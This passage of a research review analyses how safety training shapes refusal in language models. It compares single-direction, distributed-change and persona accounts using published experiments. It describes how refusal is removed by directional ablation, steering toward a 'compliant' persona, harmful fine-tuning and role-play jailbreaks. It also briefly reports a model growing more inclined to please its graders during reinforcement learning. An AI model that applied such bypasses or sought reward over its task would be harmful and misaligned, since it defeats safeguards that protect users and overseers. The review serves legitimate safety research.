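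*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the claim to all the main training methods, including RLHF. It argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction and because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute the signal. But its derivation assumes training to predict the next token in a fixed text. RLHF scores answers that the model writes itself, so the derivation does not show whether early tokens also receive stronger gradients there.

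The concentration in the first tokens also depends on the format of the training replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request in writing, state a decision, and then reply. The KL divergence between its trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The model therefore still had a point of control, but it was the written decision, which came after some reasoning.

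### Three training objectives compared

If the wording of refusals shapes their geometry, models that learn to give reasons before refusing should differ from models that learn stock phrases. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training three versions each of the Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B base models. They trained one version with plain supervised fine-tuning, one on written reasoning that justified each decision to answer or refuse, and one with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which learns from preferred and rejected answers, like DPO, but needs no separate reference model.

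In all three models, the difference-in-means directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. The plain and ORPO versions' directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning version's. In Gemma's later layers, for instance, the cosine between the plain and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. The directions also differed in strength across layers. In Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 in the plain and ORPO versions, but grew gradually through the network in the reasoning version.

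Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but this is strictly true only of the two supervised versions, which used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needed pairs of answers, so it used a set of 11,179 prompts. This mismatch strengthens the main finding, because the plain and ORPO versions had more similar refusal directions than the two supervised versions did, despite having less training data in common.

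Labunets's mechanism is a possible explanation. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen began their replies to both harmful and harmless requests with the marker that opens their reasoning. Training on that first token doesn't teach the model to separate the two kinds of request, so the separation has to come from later tokens, whose wording varies more. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning version often omitted the marker in reply to direct harmful requests, and its refusal direction was also distinct.

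The versions also behaved differently, which makes their directions harder to compare. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests the version answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it refused. Most of the harmful requests were written as jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
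| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Gemma's plain version refused over a third of the harmless requests, while its reasoning version refused almost none. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may differ between these versions because one distinguishes such prompts more accurately, even if both produce refusals in the same way.

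Activation patching showed that the models also differed in which components affected refusal. In Gemma's plain and ORPO versions, all the components the team tested contributed by similar amounts, while the reasoning version relied more heavily on a few MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs contributed most under every training objective, so the base model matters as well as the training. Dozens of components can write along the same direction, so an even spread across components does not imply many refusal directions. When the team ran the same Gemma version twice, 7 per cent of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, so small differences between the versions may be unreliable.

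Nguyen and colleagues added refusal directions but did not ablate them, so their results do not show whether reasoning makes refusal harder to ablate. The side effects of steering depended heavily on the model. At moderate strength, adding the direction cut the plain Llama version's score on general knowledge questions from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent and the reasoning version's from 31.5 to 24.5 per cent. At twice that strength, the scores fell to 0 and 4 per cent. Gemma's scores stayed within a few points under all three objectives.

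Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training while teaching it to refuse anyway. Labunets cites earlier work which found that erasing the refusal direction comes close to the most damaging disturbance of this kind, so a model that learned to refuse despite such disturbances might have to rely on more than one direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) offers a way to test this. It computes a direction for a model trained this way and for one with ordinary supervised safety training, erases each model's own direction at every layer, and counts how many of 520 harmful requests the model then accepts. It also erases the other model's direction from each. Both comparisons are needed because a model may resist the other's direction only because its own has moved. The test also bears on Labunets's mechanism, because disturbing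 the activations does not change how the training refusals begin. If it changes the geometry, something besides repeated openings must affect how concentrated refusal is.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Labunets's formula has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. In the basic policy-gradient method, the model writes an answer that begins with token y, and the training step pulls the activation along

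$$A\Big(w_y-\sum_k p_k\,w_k\Big)$$

where A is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. A refusal that scores well pulls the activation towards its opening word, just as in supervised training. A harmful answer that scores badly pushes the activation away from its own opening.

Reinforcement learning differs mainly in that the openings come from the model's own answers. If the model begins 80 per cent of its refusals the same way after supervised fine-tuning, most of the refusals rewarded in reinforcement learning will begin that way too. The optimum of the RLHF objective preserves this pattern because it keeps the relative probabilities of answers that earn equal rewards. As long as the reward does not depend on how a refusal begins, the share stays at 80 per cent and the stable rank of the openings at 1.25. The concentration would then carry over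 from supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with how little OLMo 2's refusal direction changed after that stage.

Reinforcement learning may also concentrate weight changes for reasons unrelated to refusal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when models were trained to reason, keeping only the largest rank-1 part of each weight change recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement across 8 models and 7 training algorithms. A later version reports the same pattern across 13 models and 10 algorithms. This rank-1 part also changed almost linearly during training, so its early changes predicted its later ones.

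A rank-1 change to a weight matrix adds a multiple of one fixed vector to every output. If that vector is (3, 4), one input might add (6, 8) and another (15, 20), but every addition lies along the same line. Experiments on reasoning suggest that reinforcement learning may commonly produce low-dimensional changes. The comparison with refusal is loose because the experiments didn't concern refusal and a model contains many weight matrices, each with its own dominant change. Refusal directions also appear in models that had only supervised training.

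Researchers are now developing a broader theory of how reinforcement learning spreads behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. The announcement reports checks across reinforcement learning pipelines but mentions no test on refusal, so the framework does not yet provide direct evidence about it.

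*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to become a reward seeker. Training strengthens a skill specific to one environment only when that environment comes up, but it strengthens a general strategy, such as seeking reward, in every environment. In the toy model, a general strategy that is very rare at first can outcompete specialized skills if training is varied enough.

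Experiments with real models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please whatever graded it as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by comparing Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

The same reasoning suggests another cause of concentration in refusal, one that doesn't depend on wording. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of ten kinds of harmful request, including fraud. Every harmful example strengthens a refusal signal common to all ten kinds, but only one in ten strengthens a signal specific to fraud. Other things being equal, the common signal grows ten times as fast at first. Once it is strong enough to cause refusals, the specific signals add little.

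If training favors a common signal because it is useful for every kind of harmful request, training on more kinds should make refusal more concentrated, even if every refusal begins differently. But if repeated openings are the cause, as Labunets proposes, varying the openings should affect concentration much more than varying the requests. Labunets's fine-tuning experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it varied the openings but used requests about only one subject, chemistry. An experiment that started from a base model and varied the openings and the kinds of request independently could show how much each contributes.

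## The account of many small changes that bypass harmful behaviour

A rival to the single-direction account holds that training makes many small weight changes, none of them important alone, which together route the model's activations around the parts that produce harmful text. Both accounts describe an override that leaves those parts in place, but the rival does not attribute it to a single direction. Training could change nearly every weight and still concentrate refusal in one direction of the activations, so widespread weight changes alone don't rule out the single-direction account. The first evidence for the rival account came from work on toxic language, not refusal.

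### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium to avoid insults and obscenities, then compared the model before and after training. GPT-2 only continues text, so the experiment did not involve refusing requests.

Their analysis depends on how an MLP works. Each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The output of the MLP is

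$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

The neuron applies a function σ to the dot product of its key with the incoming activation x, multiplies its value vector by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the team trained a linear probe on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

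For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic in each pair. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet the weights hardly changed, and all of them, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their versions before DPO.

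DPO made the toxic neurons less active by shifting their input, the residual stream, in a consistent direction out of the region that activates them. This offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers.

Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and a prompt produces the activation (0.5, 2). The dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If training makes each of 100 earlier neurons add −0.006 to the first entry, the entry falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the toxic neuron becomes inactive. Undoing any one of these changes would raise the entry only to −0.094, so the neuron would stay inactive.

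Training moved most of the value vectors in the opposite direction to the offset. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the effect of the movement. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training adds 0.06 to its value vector, its contribution changes by −0.006. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, so these reversed contributions add up.

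The team suggests that the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the changes small and widespread. That is plausible, but the penalty restricts the weights only indirectly, and a short training run with small steps would also keep them close to their starting values.

Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect without further training by enlarging the keys of seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. The toxic neurons still worked, which is good evidence that DPO had overridden them.

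The rise in toxicity after enlarging the seven keys is weaker evidence that the offset had been holding toxicity down. Enlarging a key doesn't change which activations have a positive dot product with it, so the −0.1 in the example would only become more negative. The seven neurons must have produced more toxicity wherever they were still active, and enlarging their keys might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. Testing this on the original model would show how much of the rise came from undoing DPO.

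### What the toxic neurons leave unexplained

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, who led the GPT-2 study, corrected that study in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this change should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

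| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Most of the fall in toxicity came from slight changes that DPO made to the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of these neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction (the direction of the probe), and the rest contributed more. The total decrease and the total increase were both large, and the fall in toxicity was the small difference between them.

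The team sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their activations after DPO lowered toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278, which was below DPO's score in two models and slightly above it in the other two. This result is less surprising because the team changed only the half of the neurons that reduced toxicity and left out the half that increased it. The four groups are the four combinations of two signs, so they need not be four mechanisms.

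Lee and colleagues thought the offset reduced toxicity by quieting a few toxic neurons. According to Yang and colleagues, the offset instead reduces toxicity mostly by itself, because a great many neurons each add slightly less along the toxicity direction. Both teams agree that the toxic neurons remain in the model.

The same experiments give some support to a single direction. Subtracting the probe's direction in the last layer produced 50 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in Mistral, 63 per cent in Llama, 70 per cent in GPT-2 and 94 per cent in Gemma. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons can therefore have much of its effect along one direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity may need more than one. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so the division into four groups no longer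 made sense.

Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in such a model could bring harmful behaviour back. The closest test for refusal is Korznikov's experiment, in which even long random vectors rarely produced harmful replies. Refusal may be harder to disrupt because it depends mainly on the first few tokens, whereas avoiding toxic language depends on word choice throughout the reply.

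### What safety training does to unsafe inputs

Refusal also involves a decision about the request, and the toxicity experiments included no such decision. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an invented language so that they could control every part of that decision. Each input combines a task with something to perform it on, and the combination determines whether the input is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless when the object is a bicycle but not when it is a weapon. The models first learned to carry out every task. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, the counterpart of a refusal. The team compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method that also makes the unsafe answer less likely.

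After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters, most clearly in the later layers. To find out why, the team took one MLP weight matrix and subtracted its values before training, W, from its values afterward. The outputs of the difference, ΔW, lay mostly along directions in which W produced little output. ΔW also responded much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones.

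For instance, let W turn an input (a, b) into (a, 0), and let ΔW turn it into (0, b). A safe input is (2, 0) and an unsafe one is (2, 3). Before safety training, both produce (2, 0), so later layers process them identically. After training adds ΔW, the safe input still produces (2, 0), but the unsafe one produces (2, 3), and later layers can use the 3 to trigger a refusal. The 2 is unchanged, so the model keeps the information it needs for the task.

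This is an override, but it looks closer to the single-direction account than to an offset spread over the whole network. A single direction accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation among unsafe inputs (a stable rank of about 1.6), compared with 12 per cent among safe ones (a stable rank of about 8.3). Labunets's explanation predicts this concentration, because every refusal in the invented language is the same token.

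The team also added ΔW at different strengths, and the clusters moved further apart as the strength increased. Going beyond full strength made the supervised models more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their performance on safe inputs. If ΔW had mixed safety with other behaviour, strengthening it would probably have harmed that performance more.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. This comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well, because the chat versions had gone through all of post-training and their weights also changed with whatever else they learned. The artificial models also seem too simple in one respect. Successful jailbreaks in them produced activations like those of safe inputs, whereas Zhao's team found that the harm signal in real chat models often stayed high during a jailbreak.

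### Safety training and other training use the same weights

If safety training changed a model's weights along distinct directions, a developer could protect those directions during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the main directions of the change. They then trained the aligned model further, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on harmful questions and answers.

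The team kept only the part of each of these new updates that lay along the main alignment directions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered for the harmful training but not for the maths. The table gives the results for keeping a quarter of the possible directions. Maths scores run from 0 to 1, and a language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

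| Model | Maths, before → after full training | Maths, main / random directions | Harmfulness, before → after full training | Harmfulness, main / random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
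| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main alignment directions are simply those along which any change to the weights has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the main directions beat the random ones by at most 0.01 on maths, which is a tenth or less of the full effect of maths training. For harmfulness, their advantage was 20 to 30 per cent of the full effect. Alignment directions in the larger models may therefore have some special connection to safety, even if not an exclusive one.

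The team's other tests are clearer evidence against a separate safety subspace. They trained models on maths data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in maths. They also compared the main directions of the different updates. The updates from alignment and harmful training, which have opposite effects on safety, were never the pair that overlapped most. When the team trained models on safety data alone, the update overlapped more with the one from maths training than with the one from harmful training. They found the same pattern when they used DPO for the safety training.

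Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They taught chat models to refuse jailbreaks using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition that can use only a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3 to 0.45 per cent and lowered the score on general knowledge questions only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the weights on the same data also stopped the jailbreaks, but the knowledge score fell to 9.3. Unlike the full update, the LoRA update was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the model's existing weights.

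The two results are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with the model's existing weights, much as Jain and colleagues did. Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with later updates for other tasks. Safety training could change the weights in directions that the existing weights did not use, and maths training could then change them in the same directions. The training method also matters because LoRA restricts an update to a few directions, whatever the task.

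Later papers still try to isolate safety, in different ways. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also describes safety directions as mixed up with unrelated concepts in a model's activations, but proposes that they separate once a sparse autoencoder has split the activations into features. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) lets later training change a weight matrix's response only to inputs that harmful prompts hardly produce, so the model's behaviour on harmful prompts stays almost the same. This method doesn't need safety to have its own directions in the alignment update.

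### How a refusal direction can work without a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that refusal directions control refusal in a finished model, but they deny that such a direction is a subspace that encodes only safety and remains stable under further training. Their weight experiments are compatible with a working refusal direction because several weight changes can combine into one change in the activations.

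Suppose one neuron adds (3, 1) to a model's activation and another adds (−3, 1). The model uses the first entry for maths and refuses when the second reaches 2. A harmful request activates both neurons, which together add (0, 2), so the model refuses. A maths problem activates only the first neuron, which adds (3, 1). Erasing the second entry from the activations stops the refusal and leaves the 3 that the maths problem needs, whereas deleting the first neuron stops the refusal but also removes the 3.

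Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in the activations. They compared the directions along which activations were largest for maths problems and for two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for all three overlapped more than expected by chance, and those for the two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other. The team takes this as evidence against separate safe and unsafe regions.

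However, this test can miss a refusal direction, because a direction can determine behaviour while accounting for little of the activity. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and harmful prompts produce (10, 3) and (−10, 3). In both sets, the activations are largest along the first axis, so their main directions overlap completely. But the difference in means, (0, 3), separates the sets perfectly and could control refusal if later layers used it.

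The refusal direction may be the sum of many small changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and used its features to analyse the chat version. They selected the features that responded most to harmful requests and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. With 64 features, erasing the approximation cut the share of safe replies from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as erasing the refusal direction itself. Adding the approximation caused refusals about half the time. Combinations of fewer than 32 features did not control refusal reliably.

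When the team instead chose the features that responded most in the base model, only 5 of the 64 were the same, and the resulting direction worked poorly. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. On this view, Gemma's single refusal direction summarises changes to dozens of features that the model had before fine-tuning.

The approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the usual refusal direction, which is puzzling. If the refusal signal lay along the usual direction, erasing the approximation at one layer would leave 74 per cent of the signal. Either much of the usual direction has little to do with refusal, or erasing a direction at every layer has a much larger effect than a calculation for one layer suggests.

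### Reverting towards pretraining

Both accounts of the override predict that a little further training can undo safety training, because the original abilities are still there. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that, in models trained on artificial tasks, fine-tuning usually added a minimal "wrapper" over an existing ability, and that a few steps of training on a related task brought the ability back.

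Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason, which they call elasticity. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since predictable text takes few bits to store. They therefore treat training as compressing several datasets at once, and ask what happens to the fit on each when new data arrives. Under their assumptions, the loss of fit Δ is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

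$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}\;\approx\;|D_{\text{alignment}}|\;\Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit on the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as much as the fit on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker one stretches more.

The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from one large mixture of all the data, although developers train models in stages. Suppose pretraining supplies a million replies to harmful requests, of which 10 per cent are refusals, and alignment adds 1,000 more refusals. A model that matched the mixture would refuse only about 10.1 per cent of the time. Real safety training achieves refusal rates above 90 per cent because it comes last. The theory may still be right that small datasets have a weaker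 effect, but it cannot predict how fast a real model loses its alignment.

One of the team's two predictions is that models resist alignment. To test it, they saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss might mean only that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

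The other prediction is that a more thoroughly aligned model rebounds faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on smaller amounts of unsafe data. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. In similar tests, larger models and models with more pretraining also declined faster at first.

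A return to pretraining does not easily explain the order of the final scores. If all the models were returning to the same starting point, they should have ended at about the same level, and extra safe training should not have left a model less safe. The unsafe data was moving the models towards its own distribution, which differs from the pretraining distribution. Perhaps the extra safe examples taught the models to distinguish safe from unsafe answers more sharply, which made unsafe behaviour easier to learn.

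### Override or quick relearning

When training on harmful answers quickly reverses safety training, it might be uncovering knowledge that was always intact or repairing knowledge that safety training had damaged. It might also be teaching the model a new habit of complying, which would not show whether the knowledge survived. Even when measured accurately, the speed of recovery doesn't distinguish these possibilities unless there is something to compare it with.

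In their experiment with English and Korean, Lee, Foote and their co-authors also trained a randomly initialised model, for comparison, to reproduce the outputs of the English-only teacher. This model has the same target behaviour as the formerly bilingual model but has never learned Korean. If the formerly bilingual model relearns Korean faster under the same training, some of the language must have survived in its weights. The surviving part could still be a damaged remnant that makes relearning easier, rather than a complete ability that is being overridden.

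The content of the extra training matters more than its length. If a developer trains a model to comply with requests about fraud and it then answers chemistry questions correctly, the chemistry must already have been in the model. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of this if the training data included the chemistry. Interventions that supply no training data provide even stronger evidence. When Lee, Bai and colleagues enlarged seven keys in GPT-2, the model had no new examples from which to learn toxic language. Directional ablation also gives the model no new examples to learn from.

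By this standard, the elasticity experiments are modest evidence for an override, because they measured the same behaviour that the models were directly trained on. They also don't favour many small changes over a single direction, because further training could weaken one refusal direction just as quickly as cancel thousands of small offsets.

### Observations that would favour small changes

Widespread weight changes are compatible with the single-direction account, since they may all act by increasing activity along the refusal direction. The accounts conflict only if much of the effect of training doesn't depend on that direction. Researchers could test this by comparing a safety-trained model with a matched model trained the same way but without the safety examples. They would hold the safety-trained model's activity along the refusal direction at the matched model's level and leave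 every other change in place. If it then answered harmful requests as often and as accurately as the matched model, the small changes must have worked through that direction. If it still avoided harmful answers, or gave vaguer ones, the small changes would affect behaviour in some other way too.

Directional ablation is a rough version of this test, although it sets the activity to zero instead of to a matched level. It stops nearly all refusals in most chat models, which favours the view that a single direction controls refusal. Pan's finding that extra training against jailbreaks shifted activations mainly along one dominant direction favours the same view. But counting refusals would miss the effect of safety training that made answers milder or less detailed, and DPO's effect on GPT-2 was closer to this. If a chat model without its refusal direction still wrote less abusive text than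 its matched counterpart, that would favour the account of many small changes.

Many different combinations of small changes could bypass harmful behaviour, so this account predicts that a refusal direction from one team's model should have little effect in another team's version of the same base model. The only relevant comparison so far goes against this prediction, since erasing the Tulu model's refusal direction also stopped most refusals in Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining refusals could come from changes specific to Meta's training, or from the part of Meta's refusal direction that the Tulu direction doesn't capture.

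## The account of a change in the model's character

On a third account, training changes which character a model plays. A base model can continue a text as almost any kind of writer would. Post-training makes it write as a helpful assistant who, among other things, refuses harmful requests. The model could still write the harmful answers that other characters would give, so this change is also an override, but it affects the model's whole manner as well as its refusals.

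*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the account most fully. It treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a base model assigns a 1 per cent probability to the assistant being a cautious helper, who declines harmful requests 95 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent to its being an eager expert, who declines them 5 per cent of the time. Each refusal of a harmful request in the training data multiplies the odds in the helper's favour by 95/5 = 19, so after three refusals the odds are 6,859 to 99, a probability of 98.6 per cent. If the helper also avoids insults, the model will now avoid them too, although no training example covered insults. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows how training on one narrow behaviour could change behaviour broadly.

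Some evidence from base models fits this account well. Pythia 12B went from rarely refusing harmful requests to always refusing them once its prompt introduced a polite AI assistant. Marks and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version. They also report that some features are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or secretive, and that strengthening these features makes the assistant sarcastic or secretive too. But they warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than those post-training creates, which would lead researchers to overestimate how often features are inherited.

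### Persona directions and the assistant axis

A persona direction is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait or a role. Researchers usually find it by difference-in-means, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can start from only a description of the trait. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and then to show its opposite. To find a refusal direction, researchers vary the request instead of the character the model is told to adopt.

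Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants, and the models' default assistant lay near the professional end. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

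The axis seems to exist before post-training. The team added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training probably added the identity of an AI to this helpful human type.

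Lu and colleagues tested how the axis affects safety with 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to comply. Models gave harmful replies to 65 to 89 per cent of these, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful replies but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The assistant's harmlessness therefore includes more than refusing. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott where it had previously suggested sabotage.

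A gentler intervention raises activity along the axis to a minimum level and leaves it unchanged where it is already higher. This cut harmful replies to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The team chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

A role's distance from the assistant's end of the axis only partly predicts harmful replies. In Qwen, the roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies to later questions. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52.

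The character account treats refusing as part of the assistant's character, but it doesn't require the refusal direction to point along the assistant axis. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The same assistant handles both, so whatever makes it the assistant cancels out in the subtraction. The account is therefore compatible with the cosines that Zhong and Li (2026) measured between the two directions in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, which were −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

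Suppose an activation has three entries, for harm, the assistant character and refusal, in that order. A later layer sets the refusal entry equal to the harm entry if the assistant entry is at least 2, and to zero otherwise. Suppose also that harmful requests give (5, 4, 5) and harmless ones give (1, 4, 1). The difference, (4, 0, 4), is zero in the assistant entry, yet lowering that entry from 4 to 1 sets the refusal entry to zero on every request.

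### Steering towards a compliant character

Zhong and Li looked for this kind of dependence with a "compliant" persona direction. Eight instructions described an expert who answers every question fully, and eight opposing ones told the model to refuse, deflect or lecture. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the end of the prompt and added it at layer 20. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction or removing the persona direction at a later layer. The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that each model refused.

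| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
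| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes its refusal as usual, and that the persona then determines, in the late layers, whether the refusal reaches the output. They emphasise that removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8 per cent, but this only undoes the steering at the layer where they applied it. The results at later layers are more informative. Removing the direction at layer 22 mostly restored refusal, but removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of it in Llama and little in Qwen. Much of the persona signal's effect on compliance must therefore arise between these two layers.

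The evidence that the effect belongs to late layers is weaker than it looks, because a vector added at layer 20 can only affect the model from that layer on. The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 is also hard to interpret. In Llama, one classifier rated 98 per cent of the replies unsafe, but a second judge found almost no harmful information in them, so combining the two vectors may have broken the model's replies. Even without the added refusal direction, 56 per cent of the steered Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and such replies were typically incoherent or off topic.

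The persona direction might also work by cancelling the refusal direction, since their cosine was −0.18 in Llama. The researchers scaled each vector to a reference length for its layer and added three lengths of the persona direction, which subtracts 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 lengths of the refusal direction. Adding two lengths of the refusal direction at layer 22 more than makes up for this, yet Llama still refused only 42.8 per cent of requests. Unless layer 22 is too late for added refusal activity to have its full effect, the persona direction does more than cancel the refusal direction.

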